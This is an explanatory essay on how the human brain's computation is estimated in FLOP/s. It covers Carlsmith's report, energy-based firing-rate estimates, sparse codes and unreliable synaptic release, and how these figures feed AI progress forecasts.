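# Noise, redundancy and overhead in neural computation

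## How the brain's computation is estimated and what counts as overhead

Neural computation is the processing of information by nerve cells. People have long tried to estimate how much of it the human brain does (John von Neumann did so in 1958), usually as the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. Most estimates multiply the number of connections between cells by how often a signal arrives at each connection and by the number of operations one signal is worth. This counts every signal equally, which could make the estimate too high. Some signals are partly noise, meaning variation that carries no information relevant to the signal's use. Some are redundant because several cells carry the same information, and some serve to run the body. The estimate could also be too low, because single cells, and the chemicals that act on whole groups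 of them, may do much more with each signal than the multiplication assumes. The size of the brain's computation depends on the combined effect of these factors, and published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Neurons, synapses and FLOPs

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a fibre called the axon. The voltage across the cell's outer membrane is called the membrane potential. When it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. The arriving spike lets calcium into the ending, which can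 cause small sacs to release a chemical transmitter. The transmitter crosses a thin gap and pushes the receiving neuron's membrane potential up or down. The expected size of that push is the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists often treat them as the main thing a brain learns. A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, whether or not the synapse releases any transmitter.

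A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. An estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP/s describes a computer that performs the same tasks by any method, so it can be valid even if neurons don't do arithmetic. To match a brain, the computer also needs enough memory and fast enough links to it, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. Large numbers in this field usually take the form 1e15, meaning 10 to the power of 15.

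### The standard estimate

Several recent forecasts take their figure for the brain's computation from one report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people do. He consulted more than 30 experts and warned that those willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

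He tried four methods. One scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina. Another derives an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and a third infers computation from how much information the brain moves around. He puts most weight on the fourth, which he calls the mechanistic method. It estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance on tasks. The premise is that processes inside a cell affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

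The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in total. Carlsmith estimates that neurons spike 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, mainly because spikes use energy. Many older estimates used 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith's rates give 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second.

The remaining input is the number of FLOPs per event. Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. No multiplication is necessary, because a spike is either there or not. His high estimate is 100 FLOPs. An earlier estimate by Sarpeshkar had allotted 40 FLOPs to tracking how the electrical effect of an event develops over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith added a margin for whatever else he might be missing.

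| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The two totals differ by four orders of magnitude. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for one, and better measurement could narrow both ranges. The other two come from the number of operations assigned to each event, which depends on a judgement about what a model may leave out.

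A brain also has to turn inputs into spikes, and it has to learn. Carlsmith estimates 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the spiking (100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the neuron model is) and up to 1e17 FLOP/s for learning. He adds nothing for other forms of signalling, including neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how many neurons respond or learn. These are mostly slower, less precisely aimed or less common, and he thinks they would not raise the total much even where they matter. He says himself that the matching ranges do not independently confirm each other, because he began with one FLOP per synaptic event and then looked at what a margin of 10 to 100 times that would cover.

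The multiplication counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives, and the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, this takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, even without any biological detail.

The assumed firing rate can change the total just as much. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s for the human brain. It uses a rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the recovery period after each spike. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and the same 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, the estimate drops to about 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. A brain has far too little energy to run all its neurons at their maximum rate, so the larger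 estimate describes a capacity that no brain could use.

Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. These probabilities express his personal confidence, and he says neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

### Simulating a brain, matching it, and the least that would do

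The claim about 1e15 concerns how much is enough, and Carlsmith explains the limits of such a claim with a bridge analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If a brick bridge already stands there, you can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough. You won't learn the minimum, because you have studied only one example and have no theory of efficient bridges. If the existing bridge is steel, you can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to it has no definite meaning until you say in what respect.

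So there are three different amounts that a number for the brain could refer to.

The FLOP/s needed to simulate a neuron or circuit depend on how much physical detail the modeller chooses to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for the whole brain, which Carlsmith collects, range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

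Functional cost, which Carlsmith wants to estimate, is the FLOP/s needed to reproduce only the input-output behaviour that matters for the task. His example tasks include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. He sets aside consciousness and anything else beyond turning inputs into outputs, and where a task needs a body he counts only the brain's part. Functional cost still follows the brain's own division of labour among circuits, so a replacement for a circuit has to turn the same inputs into the same useful outputs.

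The minimum computation is the least that any system would need for the tasks, using any method. The brain's computation gives only an upper bound on it. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, thought there were at least a few tasks that take up most of the brain's resources and that it performs with close to maximally efficient methods. If he is right, the brain's figure is also evidence of how large the minimum is for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

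Overhead is activity or machinery that a system doing the same cognitive tasks on other hardware could leave out, even if the brain needs it. The comparison is with functional cost and minimum cost. For example, every neuron has pumps in its membrane that maintain its sodium and potassium concentrations. The brain could not produce spikes or thought without them, but a computer could reproduce the neuron's outputs without them, so they are overhead. A simulation detailed enough to include the pumps would still spend computation on them. Other overhead appears only in comparison with minimum cost. A circuit may do something useful in a roundabout way that evolution never had the chance to redesign, and replacing it part by part would preserve the inefficiency.

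Removing overhead lowers the standard estimate only if the estimate included it. The estimate counts synaptic events, so leaving out the ion pumps doesn't change it. It does include spikes that repeat what other spikes have already conveyed, so a system that could do without them would need less computation. Similarly, if dendrites transform signals in elaborate ways, the total rises only where that work exceeds the 100 FLOPs per synaptic event and the million FLOP/s per neuron that the high end already allows.

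### How forecasts use the figure

Forecasts of AI progress rest on the estimate of the brain's computation, which is one reason a factor of ten in it matters. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that human lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP, based on 1e15 FLOP/s for thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds. They compare this with 1e29 FLOP, their March 2025 projection for training GPT-6. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be about five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.

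In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could surpass the brain by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of about 12. The largest item in their estimate is that brains see too little data. A scaling rule for language models recommends about 20 units of training text per adjustable parameter, while a brain has perhaps 1e14 synapses and, at one data point per second, takes in about 1e9 data points in thirty years. They value this item at a factor of 10 to 100,000, but one data point per second is a guess, and a fuller count of what the eyes and ears deliver would shrink the factor. They add further factors for more relevant and better-organised data, variation between people, better learning algorithms, and better coordination than language permits. Multiplied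 together, the low ends come to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to about 14, which they cut to 10 because the same gain may appear under more than one heading.

That list does not include noise or redundancy in neural signalling. The closest entry, worth a factor of 3 to 100, covers physical constraints on the brain's algorithms. Signals have to cross a three-dimensional organ at modest speed, distant regions cannot share one set of weights, and each synapse changes only on information available nearby. If noise and redundancy are large, they would have to enter through the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s puts lifetime learning between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. The gap between GPT-6 and a person, which is five orders of magnitude at 1e15 FLOP/s, could then be anywhere from three to seven. With a lower figure for the brain, AI training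 looks more wasteful by comparison and has further to improve. But subtracting some waste from the brain's figure and then claiming it again as room for improvement beyond the brain would count it twice.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same 1e15 FLOP/s but adjusts it upward instead. Over a year, that rate comes to about 3e22 FLOP. The model uses 1e24 FLOP per year as the computation needed for the hardest tasks, one to two orders of magnitude more, on the grounds that the brain is "known to be highly efficient", and allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. (This matches the lifetime figure only by coincidence, since one covers a year of running and the other thirty years of learning.) This need not contradict Forethought, because a brain could learn slowly and still use what it has learned very efficiently. But the adjustment depends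 on what kind of efficiency is meant. The brain runs on only about 20 watts, but an organ can use little energy and still devote many of its signals to repetition.

### Discounts and multipliers

Two possible corrections to the standard estimate would move it in opposite directions. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter companion to the full study, gives the reasons for each.

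The argument for applying a multiplier, which could raise the total above 1e17 FLOP/s, is that the estimate leaves out some of the brain's computation. Spike timing may matter at a finer resolution than the simple models allow, dendrites may compute a good deal before a neuron fires, and learning may need more than a few operations per event. One artificial network imitates a single cortical neuron in detail, and if every neuron needed as much computation as that network, the whole brain would need around 1e21 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s as its unit for one brain and gives the range in the literature as 1e15 to 1e17. It says that adding dendrites, and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), would raise the figure by orders of magnitude.

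The estimate may need to be discounted, possibly to below 1e13 FLOP/s, because much of what it counts may not be separate computation. Neurons are noisy and many of them do similar things, so modelling each neuron and synapse may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to build the brain within limits on volume, energy, growth and genome size, and could never redesign it from scratch. Applying the same kind of component-counting to a man-made computer can also overstate how many FLOP/s it delivers.

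Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more compelling than the reasons for a higher one, but he cautions that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is sufficient than that it is required. The experts he spoke to disagreed about the burden of proof. Some started from simple neuron models that have had some success and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others started from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before removing anything. Swapping in the simpler model and checking whether performance on the task suffers would settle the disagreement, but neither side can run this test on most circuits outside the sensory and motor systems, because neuroscientists do not know what tasks those circuits perform.

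Some mechanisms could either raise or lower the estimate. For example, synapses release their transmitter partly at random. If this randomness is mere unreliability, the estimate should be lower, because a computer can do the same job with fewer, dependable connections. If the brain uses the randomness in computing, a model has to reproduce it, which adds computation. Carlsmith guessed that the addition would be small, since drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes few operations. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

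## How often neurons fire and how many operations that implies

The standard estimate multiplies by the average firing rate, so a rate ten times too high makes the total ten times too high. Published guesses at this rate have differed by more than guesses at the number of synapses. Among the early estimates that Carlsmith collects, Merkle (1989) multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 spikes per second and got 1e16 operations per second. Bostrom (1998) used 5e14 synapses, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 1e17. Kurzweil (1999) assumed 200 calculations per second for each of 1e14 connections, for a total of 2e16.

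Lennie (2003) notes in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* that neurons in a monkey busy with a task can reach such rates, firing up to 100 times per second, at least briefly. But it is a mistake to treat a busy neuron as an average one. Lennie estimates that neurons in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, fire an average of 0.16 times per second. At that rate, Bostrom's 5e16 signals per second become 8e13.

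### From glucose to spikes

Most of the energy a spike requires is used afterward, when pumps in the membrane push out the sodium that flowed into the cell and bring back the potassium that flowed out, both along the axon and at the synapses the spike reaches. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. Dividing the ATP the cortex has available for spikes by the ATP one spike uses gives the number of spikes the cortex can sustain. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, worked out how much energy each process uses in rat neurons, and Lennie scaled their figures up to human size.

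His calculation starts with 475 grams of cortex, which uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose, that makes 3.4e21 ATP per minute. Drugs that block the pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7e21 of this. Keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltage takes 1.3e21. The remaining 3.9e20 is available for the spikes of 19 billion neurons, or about 3.4e8 ATP per second for each neuron. Reversing the ion flows from one spike takes 2.2e9 ATP, so a cortical neuron has enough energy to fire about once every six seconds.

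A spike uses this much energy because it reaches so many synapses. Lennie estimates that the average neuron makes 17,500 synapses, half of which respond to any given spike. The resulting currents in the receiving cells account for 52% of the spike's energy use, and carrying the spike along the axon accounts for another 33%. If neurons fired 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 spikes per second it would use more than the whole body normally does.

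The figure of 0.16 spikes per second is uncertain because it comes from subtracting one large number from another, so a modest error in either changes the remainder a lot. In Lennie's supplement, the rate drops to 0.02 if the pumps use 40% of the cortex's ATP instead of 50%, and rises to 0.30 if they use 60%. The highest glucose measurement in the literature would give 0.51. When Lennie chose several values that all allowed more spikes, he got 0.94.

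Lennie took his figure for the energy used to propagate spikes from Attwell and Laughlin's budget, which assumed that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, as in the squid giant axon. Later measurements in mammalian cortical neurons gave 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the rat budget with the new value, and the share of signalling energy used by the spikes themselves fell from 47% to 21%. Reducing Lennie's propagation figure in the same proportion raises his estimated firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.22, a small change compared with his other uncertainties. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, also concludes that earlier budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but adds that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle transmitter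 vesicles, which would lower the rate again.

There is a larger disagreement about how much of the brain's energy spiking uses. Lennie estimates 13% for the cortex. Raichle's *The restless brain* (2015) gives 60–80% of the whole brain's energy for the release and recycling of transmitter that spikes set off, though it advises caution about the basis for that figure. If each spike used as much energy as Lennie calculated, and spiking took 60–80% of the cortex's energy, neurons would fire 0.7 to 1.0 times per second. The disagreement therefore changes the estimated average rate by a factor of about six, but the rate stays at or below one spike per second.

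Lennie also had to assume that human neurons are scaled-up rat neurons, and two later findings count against that. MIT News reports that the density of ion channels rose with neuron size in nearly every mammal the researchers examined, but was much lower than expected in humans. Fewer channels probably mean less leakage at rest, which would leave more energy for spikes. If human neurons use half as much energy at rest as Lennie thought (an illustrative figure), his method gives about 0.35 spikes per second. According to UChicago News, Wildenberg and colleagues (2021) found that neurons in the visual cortex have fewer synapses in primates than in mice. With half as many synapses per neuron, each spike would use less energy and Lennie's rate would rise by about a third. The number of synaptic events would still fall by about a third, because each spike would reach half as many synapses.

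This last case shows that the number of synapses and the firing rate cannot vary independently, a point Carlsmith raises in a note. The energy supply limits their product, which is the quantity the estimate needs. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of primate cortex by its number of synapses and gets 1.6e5 to 2.8e5 ATP per synapse per second. Lennie's figure for the energy per spike, divided among 17,500 synapses, is about 1.4e5 ATP per synaptic event. Even if the cortex spent all of its energy on spikes, each synapse would receive only one or two events per second, or up to three with the lower figure for energy per spike, so the average could not be 10.

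The rat cortex can sustain a higher average firing rate than the human cortex. Howarth and colleagues assumed an average of 4 spikes per second in the rat cortex and predicted an energy use of 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Others had measured 33 to 50, so a rat has enough energy for that rate. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. On Lennie's figures, a human cortical neuron uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's for each spike and 2.6 times as much to stay at rest. With a similar energy supply, it has to fire less, so rates from rodents, in which much of the recording is done, are a poor guide to the human average.

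The cortex also contains fewer than a quarter of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The energy argument is weaker there because more than half of the cerebellum's signalling energy maintains resting potentials, mainly those of the granule cells. Howarth and colleagues calculate that doubling the granule cells' rate from 3 to 6 spikes per second would raise total signalling energy by only 17%, so energy use is a poor guide to which rate is right. Applying a cortical rate to the whole brain, as the standard estimate does, is therefore a guess about most of its neurons. Granule cells receive few synaptic events, however, because each has only about four excitatory inputs.

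Hard thinking doesn't change the average firing rate much. Effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). If spikes use 13% of the brain's energy and all the extra energy went to them, spiking would increase by nearly 40%. Even then, an estimate that is uncertain by factors of ten can use the same rate for hard thinking and rest.

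### What electrodes miss

The energy argument gives an average over all neurons, while recordings measure particular neurons. Carlsmith reports that neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second, and that the experts he interviewed tended to assume averages of 1 to 10. Those averages are well above what the energy budget seems to allow in human cortex.

Part of the gap probably comes from how researchers find neurons to record. An electrode placed between cells detects a neuron only when it spikes, so a neuron that stays silent during the session is missing from the data, and one that spikes twice in an hour is hard to tell from background. In 230 neurons from the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised monkeys viewing only uniform light, Lennie and colleagues measured an average of 3 spikes per second, nearly twenty times Lennie's energy-based figure for humans.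 Lennie thought it likely that such recordings substantially over-represent active cells. Barth and Poulet (2012), whom Carlsmith quotes, reached a similar conclusion from methods that pick cells without regard to their activity. Shoham and colleagues (2005) discuss an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent", meaning that they fire very rarely. They also list exceptions, including the Purkinje cells that carry the cerebellum's output.

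Missing the quiet cells matters because firing rates vary so much. Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014) describe the rates as log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, so most cells have low rates and a few have very high ones. If a neuron one standard deviation above the middle of that curve fires three times as often as the median neuron, the mean rate is almost twice the median, and the busiest tenth of the neurons sends about 43% of the spikes. With a factor of five, that tenth sends about 63%. Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* describes the same pattern in people. The cells that researchers typically record in patients fire tens to hundreds of times per second, while most of the rest may fire a few times per minute or less.

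The number of synaptic events depends on the mean firing rate, which is the hardest quantity to estimate from a sample like this. An electrode that favours busy cells makes the estimate too high, and a small sample that misses the busiest ones makes it too low. The energy budget avoids both problems because it covers every cell, recorded or not. Carlsmith's range, which rests mainly on that budget, still seems right for the cortex, though the low end has more support than the high end. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes from Lennie's work that an average much above one spike per second is unlikely.

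### Counting events or counting time-steps

All of this matters only if the computer does its work when a spike arrives, as the standard estimate assumes, and not at every time-step. A synapse whose weight isn't changing has nothing to contribute between spikes, so a program can skip it until the next one. For a brain with 1e15 synapses, the two ways of counting compare like this:

| When each synapse needs an update | Updates per second | Energy use at that firing rate |
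|---|---|---|
| At each spike, 0.16 per second | 1.6e14 | What the cortex uses now, on Lennie's best estimate |
| At each spike, 1 per second | 1e15 | Slightly beyond his most generous case |
| At each spike, 10 per second | 1e16 | About four times what the whole brain uses, for the cortex alone |
| Every millisecond, spike or no spike | 1e18 | The count does not depend on the firing rate |

At one FLOP per update, the middle column is also the number of FLOP/s. With a rate of 0.16, the stepping program performs more than 6,000 updates for every one that a spike calls for. None of the extra updates changes the result if the weights are constant between spikes. They are a cost of the program, and including them in a figure for the brain mixes up the two. (If weights do change between spikes, as some models of learning require, some of that work becomes necessary.)

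Working simulations often combine the two methods. Carlsmith describes one by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) that updates neurons at every step and synapses only when a spike arrives. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports on networks of 1.5 billion neurons with 100 to 1,000 incoming synapses each. Networks with more synapses took longer to run because they had more arriving spikes to add up. Running time also depends on the firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) tuned its test networks to an average of 7.6 spikes per second, more than forty times Lennie's figure for the cortex, so their running times are a poor indication of what a brain firing at human rates would need.

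Below roughly one spike per second, the total computation hardly depends on the firing rate, because updating the neurons can take more operations than processing the synaptic events. A simple "integrate-and-fire" model, which adds up a neuron's inputs, lets the sum leak away and produces a spike at a threshold, takes 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. For 1e11 neurons that is 5e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s, several times more than the 1.6e14 that the synapses need at 0.16 spikes per second. Updating neurons only when they receive input would save little, because even at that rate a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives about 1,600 events per second, more than one per millisecond.

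### Silent neurons and sparse codes

If the energy supply allows so few spikes, most neurons must be quiet at any moment. Lennie counts 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal and calculates that the human cortex has enough energy for only 1 in 312 neurons to fire this strongly at once, assuming that all the others are silent. In a strongly stimulated visual cortex, where glucose use rises by about half, he estimates that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63 neurons can do so, with 1 in 63 more probable.

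It isn't clear whether the quiet neurons are doing anything. They may be part of a sparse code, in which a few active neurons out of many represent each thing and the silence of the others also carries information. Spikes use energy, so a code that needs fewer of them has an advantage. Suppose a group of neurons has to distinguish 1,000 things. Ten neurons are enough if each combination of active and silent cells can represent a different thing, since there are 1,024 combinations, and on average five of the ten will be active. Forty-six neurons can do it with only two active at a time, because they form 1,035 different pairs. Using one neuron for each thing takes 1,000 neurons, with one active at a time.

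Lennie calculates that a strong signal uses more than 100 times as much energy as keeping the neuron at rest for the same period. If the ratio is 100 and a resting neuron uses 1 unit of energy, the ten-neuron code uses 510 units, the code with pairs uses 246, and the code with one neuron for each thing uses 1,100. The code with pairs uses the least, with about 4% of its neurons active. Lennie reports an optimum of 1% to 4% for groups that represent 100 to 1,000 things. Attwell and Laughlin, who studied rat neurons that use less energy, predicted that 15% or fewer would be active at once.

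The other possibility is that many silent neurons are spare, perhaps available for new learning. If the code is sparse, each of them should respond strongly to some stimulus, whereas if they are spare, many should respond to nothing the animal has yet met. Experimenters can't easily tell which is true, because they can show an animal only a tiny part of what it might encounter. The answer makes little difference to an estimate that counts events, since a silent neuron sends no spikes either way. It makes a large difference to an estimate based on the number of neurons or on time-steps, which would count in full cells that might be idle.

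Whether a sparse code counts as overhead depends on the computer that replaces the brain. In the example above, a cell that takes input from the whole group needs 46 connections for the pair code and receives two events, while the ten-neuron code needs 10 connections and delivers five events on average. A computer that works only on events does fewer operations with the sparse code but has to store 4.6 times as many weights. A computer that multiplies every weight, whether or not the input is active, does fewer operations with the ten-neuron code. Extra spikes add no work, so there is no reason to copy the brain's arrangement on such a computer.

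Most AI hardware is closer to the second kind. Carlsmith cites a white paper from the chip maker Cerebras, according to which half to nearly all of the numbers that deep learning multiplies are often zero. Ordinary chips work fastest on full blocks of numbers and usually multiply the zeros too. Skipping the arithmetic alone wouldn't save much energy, since moving the numbers uses the most. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times more. A chip also has to avoid the fetch, which is difficult when the active units keep changing.

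The brain also uses more energy for communication than for computation. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) separates the energy used for computation from the energy used for spikes and other signaling between cells. It estimates that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication uses more than 20 times that. This ratio doesn't justify dividing the FLOP/s estimate by 20, because that estimate is based on the number of signals, not the energy they use, and a computer also has to move data.

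Many large language models now use a coarser kind of sparsity called mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's many blocks. The chip usually still multiplies by every weight in a chosen block, so weights are used or skipped in large groups, whereas in the brain each spike determines which synapses are active. A conventional network with 1e15 weights that used every weight ten times per second would need at least 1e16 FLOP/s, but the same number of synapses would receive 1e15 synaptic events per second at one spike per second, and 1.6e14 at Lennie's rate.

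## Why synapses often fail to transmit

In many of those 1.6e14 synaptic events per second, the spike arrives but the synapse releases no transmitter, so the receiving cell is unaffected. If most events fail this way, an estimate that counts at least one FLOP for each may be too high. The size of any overestimate depends on how often synapses fail and on how much computation it takes to tell failures from successes.

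### From spike to response

A spike that reaches the end of an axon opens calcium channels in the active zone, the patch of membrane where small sacs of transmitter (vesicles) sit ready for release. Calcium flows in, diffuses to the vesicles and binds to synaptotagmin, a protein on their surface. *Synaptotagmin Ca2+ Sensors and Their Spatial Coupling to Presynaptic Cav Channels* describes how synaptotagmin then changes shape and acts on other proteins that make the vesicle fuse with the cell's outer membrane. The transmitter enters the gap between the cells and opens channels in the receiving cell.

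The vesicle often doesn't fuse, because the calcium disperses very quickly and whether enough of it binds in time depends partly on chance. *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles* (Körber and Kuner, 2016) reviews the factors that affect the odds of fusion: how many vesicles are ready, how close they sit to the calcium channels, how much calcium enters, and how much of it other molecules bind on the way. These factors differ between types of synapse, between synapses on the same axon, and even between vesicles in the same axon ending.

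### The binomial model

Neuroscientists usually describe release with a model from the 1950s. A synapse has N release sites, each holding one vesicle. When a spike arrives, each site releases its vesicle with probability p, independently of the others, and each released vesicle produces a response of size q. Then:

- the mean response is Npq
- the variance is Np(1−p)q²
- the chance that nothing happens is (1−p)^N
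- the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) is (1−p)/(Np)

At p = 0.25, a synapse with one release site fails 75% of the time. With five sites, all of them fail together about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.237). The squared coefficient of variation drops from 3 to 0.6, so the typical fluctuation shrinks from 173% of the mean response to 77%. The squared coefficient of variation doesn't depend on q, the size of the response. Adding receptors therefore makes a synapse stronger but not more reliable, while raising p makes it both stronger and more reliable, as *Modulation of Ion Channels in the Axon* points out.

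Synapses with enough release sites almost never fail, but most synapses in the brain are not this reliable. The calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the auditory system, releases about 200 vesicles per spike, even though only about a third of its sites release one. Under the binomial model, its response varies by about 6% from spike to spike.

The term "release probability" is also ambiguous when a synapse has several release sites, because some authors use it for one vesicle and others for the whole synapse. *Intrinsic variability in Pv, RRP size, Ca2+ channel repertoire, and presynaptic potentiation* distinguishes the two. If a synapse with five ready vesicles releases at least one on 25% of spikes, each vesicle has only about a 6% chance of fusing.

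Experimenters can estimate N, p and q from recordings. The variance equals q times the mean, minus the mean squared divided by N. Changing the calcium concentration around the cells ideally changes only p, so the mean and variance move along a curve whose starting slope gives q and whose curvature gives N. Real synapses don't quite fit the model. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, note that sites differ from one another, that several vesicles can be released at once, and that responses don't always add linearly. They still find the model useful for relating a change in the response to its likely cause.

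### Facilitation and depression

A synapse's release probability changes within a fraction of a second, depending on the spikes just before. This is called short-term plasticity, and it has two main causes. Calcium left over from one spike can raise this probability for the next, which makes the response larger (facilitation). Each release also uses up a vesicle, which the cell needs time to replace, so the next response can be smaller (depression).

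Whether vesicle depletion or leftover calcium has the larger effect depends largely on the release probability, p. Take a synapse with five ready vesicles and two spikes in quick succession. If p is 0.5, the first spike releases 2.5 vesicles on average, and the second releases 1.25 because only half the vesicles remain. If p is 0.1, the first spike releases only 0.5 and leaves 4.5. If leftover calcium then doubles p to 0.2, the second spike releases 0.9, nearly twice as many as the first. Low-probability synapses therefore transmit bursts of spikes more effectively, while high-probability synapses respond most strongly to the first spike after a pause.

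### How often real synapses release

In brain slices and cultured neurons, release probability varies greatly between synapses, but estimates of the average go as high as 0.5. Borst (2010), in *The low synaptic release probability in vivo*, argues that it is much lower in living animals. If it were 0.5, depression after a recent spike should make the next response much smaller, yet in living brains the size of the response depends rather little on recent history. He suggests several reasons for the difference: slices often come from younger animals, neurons in living animals are more active, the fluid around them contains less calcium, and stray transmitter in that fluid reduces release.

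This is indirect evidence, because facilitation and depression could also cancel out at a moderate p. It points to a low p but doesn't give a number, and published estimates differ. Release probability in living animals may be as low as 10% according to *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, or as low as 20% according to *Synapses learn to utilize stochastic pre-synaptic release*. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* uses a third method, calculating the release probability that would account for the measured energy use of each synapse. It gets 0.45 for the visual cortex of adult rats and 0.31 for cats. Those results depend on assumed sizes and durations for the currents, so they can't rule out the lower figures.

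Release probability varies widely between synapses. Carlsmith cites a textbook that gives a range from below 0.1 to above 0.9 for single active zones. *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy* (Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues, 2012) imaged single axon endings in cultured hippocampal neurons and traced much of the variation to the chance that each ready vesicle fuses. *Local dendritic activity sets release probability at hippocampal synapses* (Branco, Staras and colleagues, 2008) found that neighbouring synapses on the same dendritic branch have very similar release probabilities, which suggests that the receiving cell has some control over release from the sending cell.

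A low release probability would also raise the firing rate that the cortex's energy supply can sustain. Lennie assumed that half of a neuron's synapses respond to each spike. If only a quarter did, the currents in the receiving cells would halve, each spike would use about 26% less energy, and the cortex could sustain an average of about 0.22 spikes per second per neuron instead of 0.16. Spikes would reach synapses more often, but they would trigger about a third fewer transmitter releases.

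### The argument that failure saves energy

Sending a spike down an axon uses a lot of energy, but the synaptic responses to it use even more. By Lennie's figures, if every synapse responded to every spike, each spike would use 52% more energy, and the cortex could fire about a third fewer spikes with the same energy. Transmission failures therefore make the cortex more energy-efficient if the lost responses would have carried little information that the receiving neuron could use.

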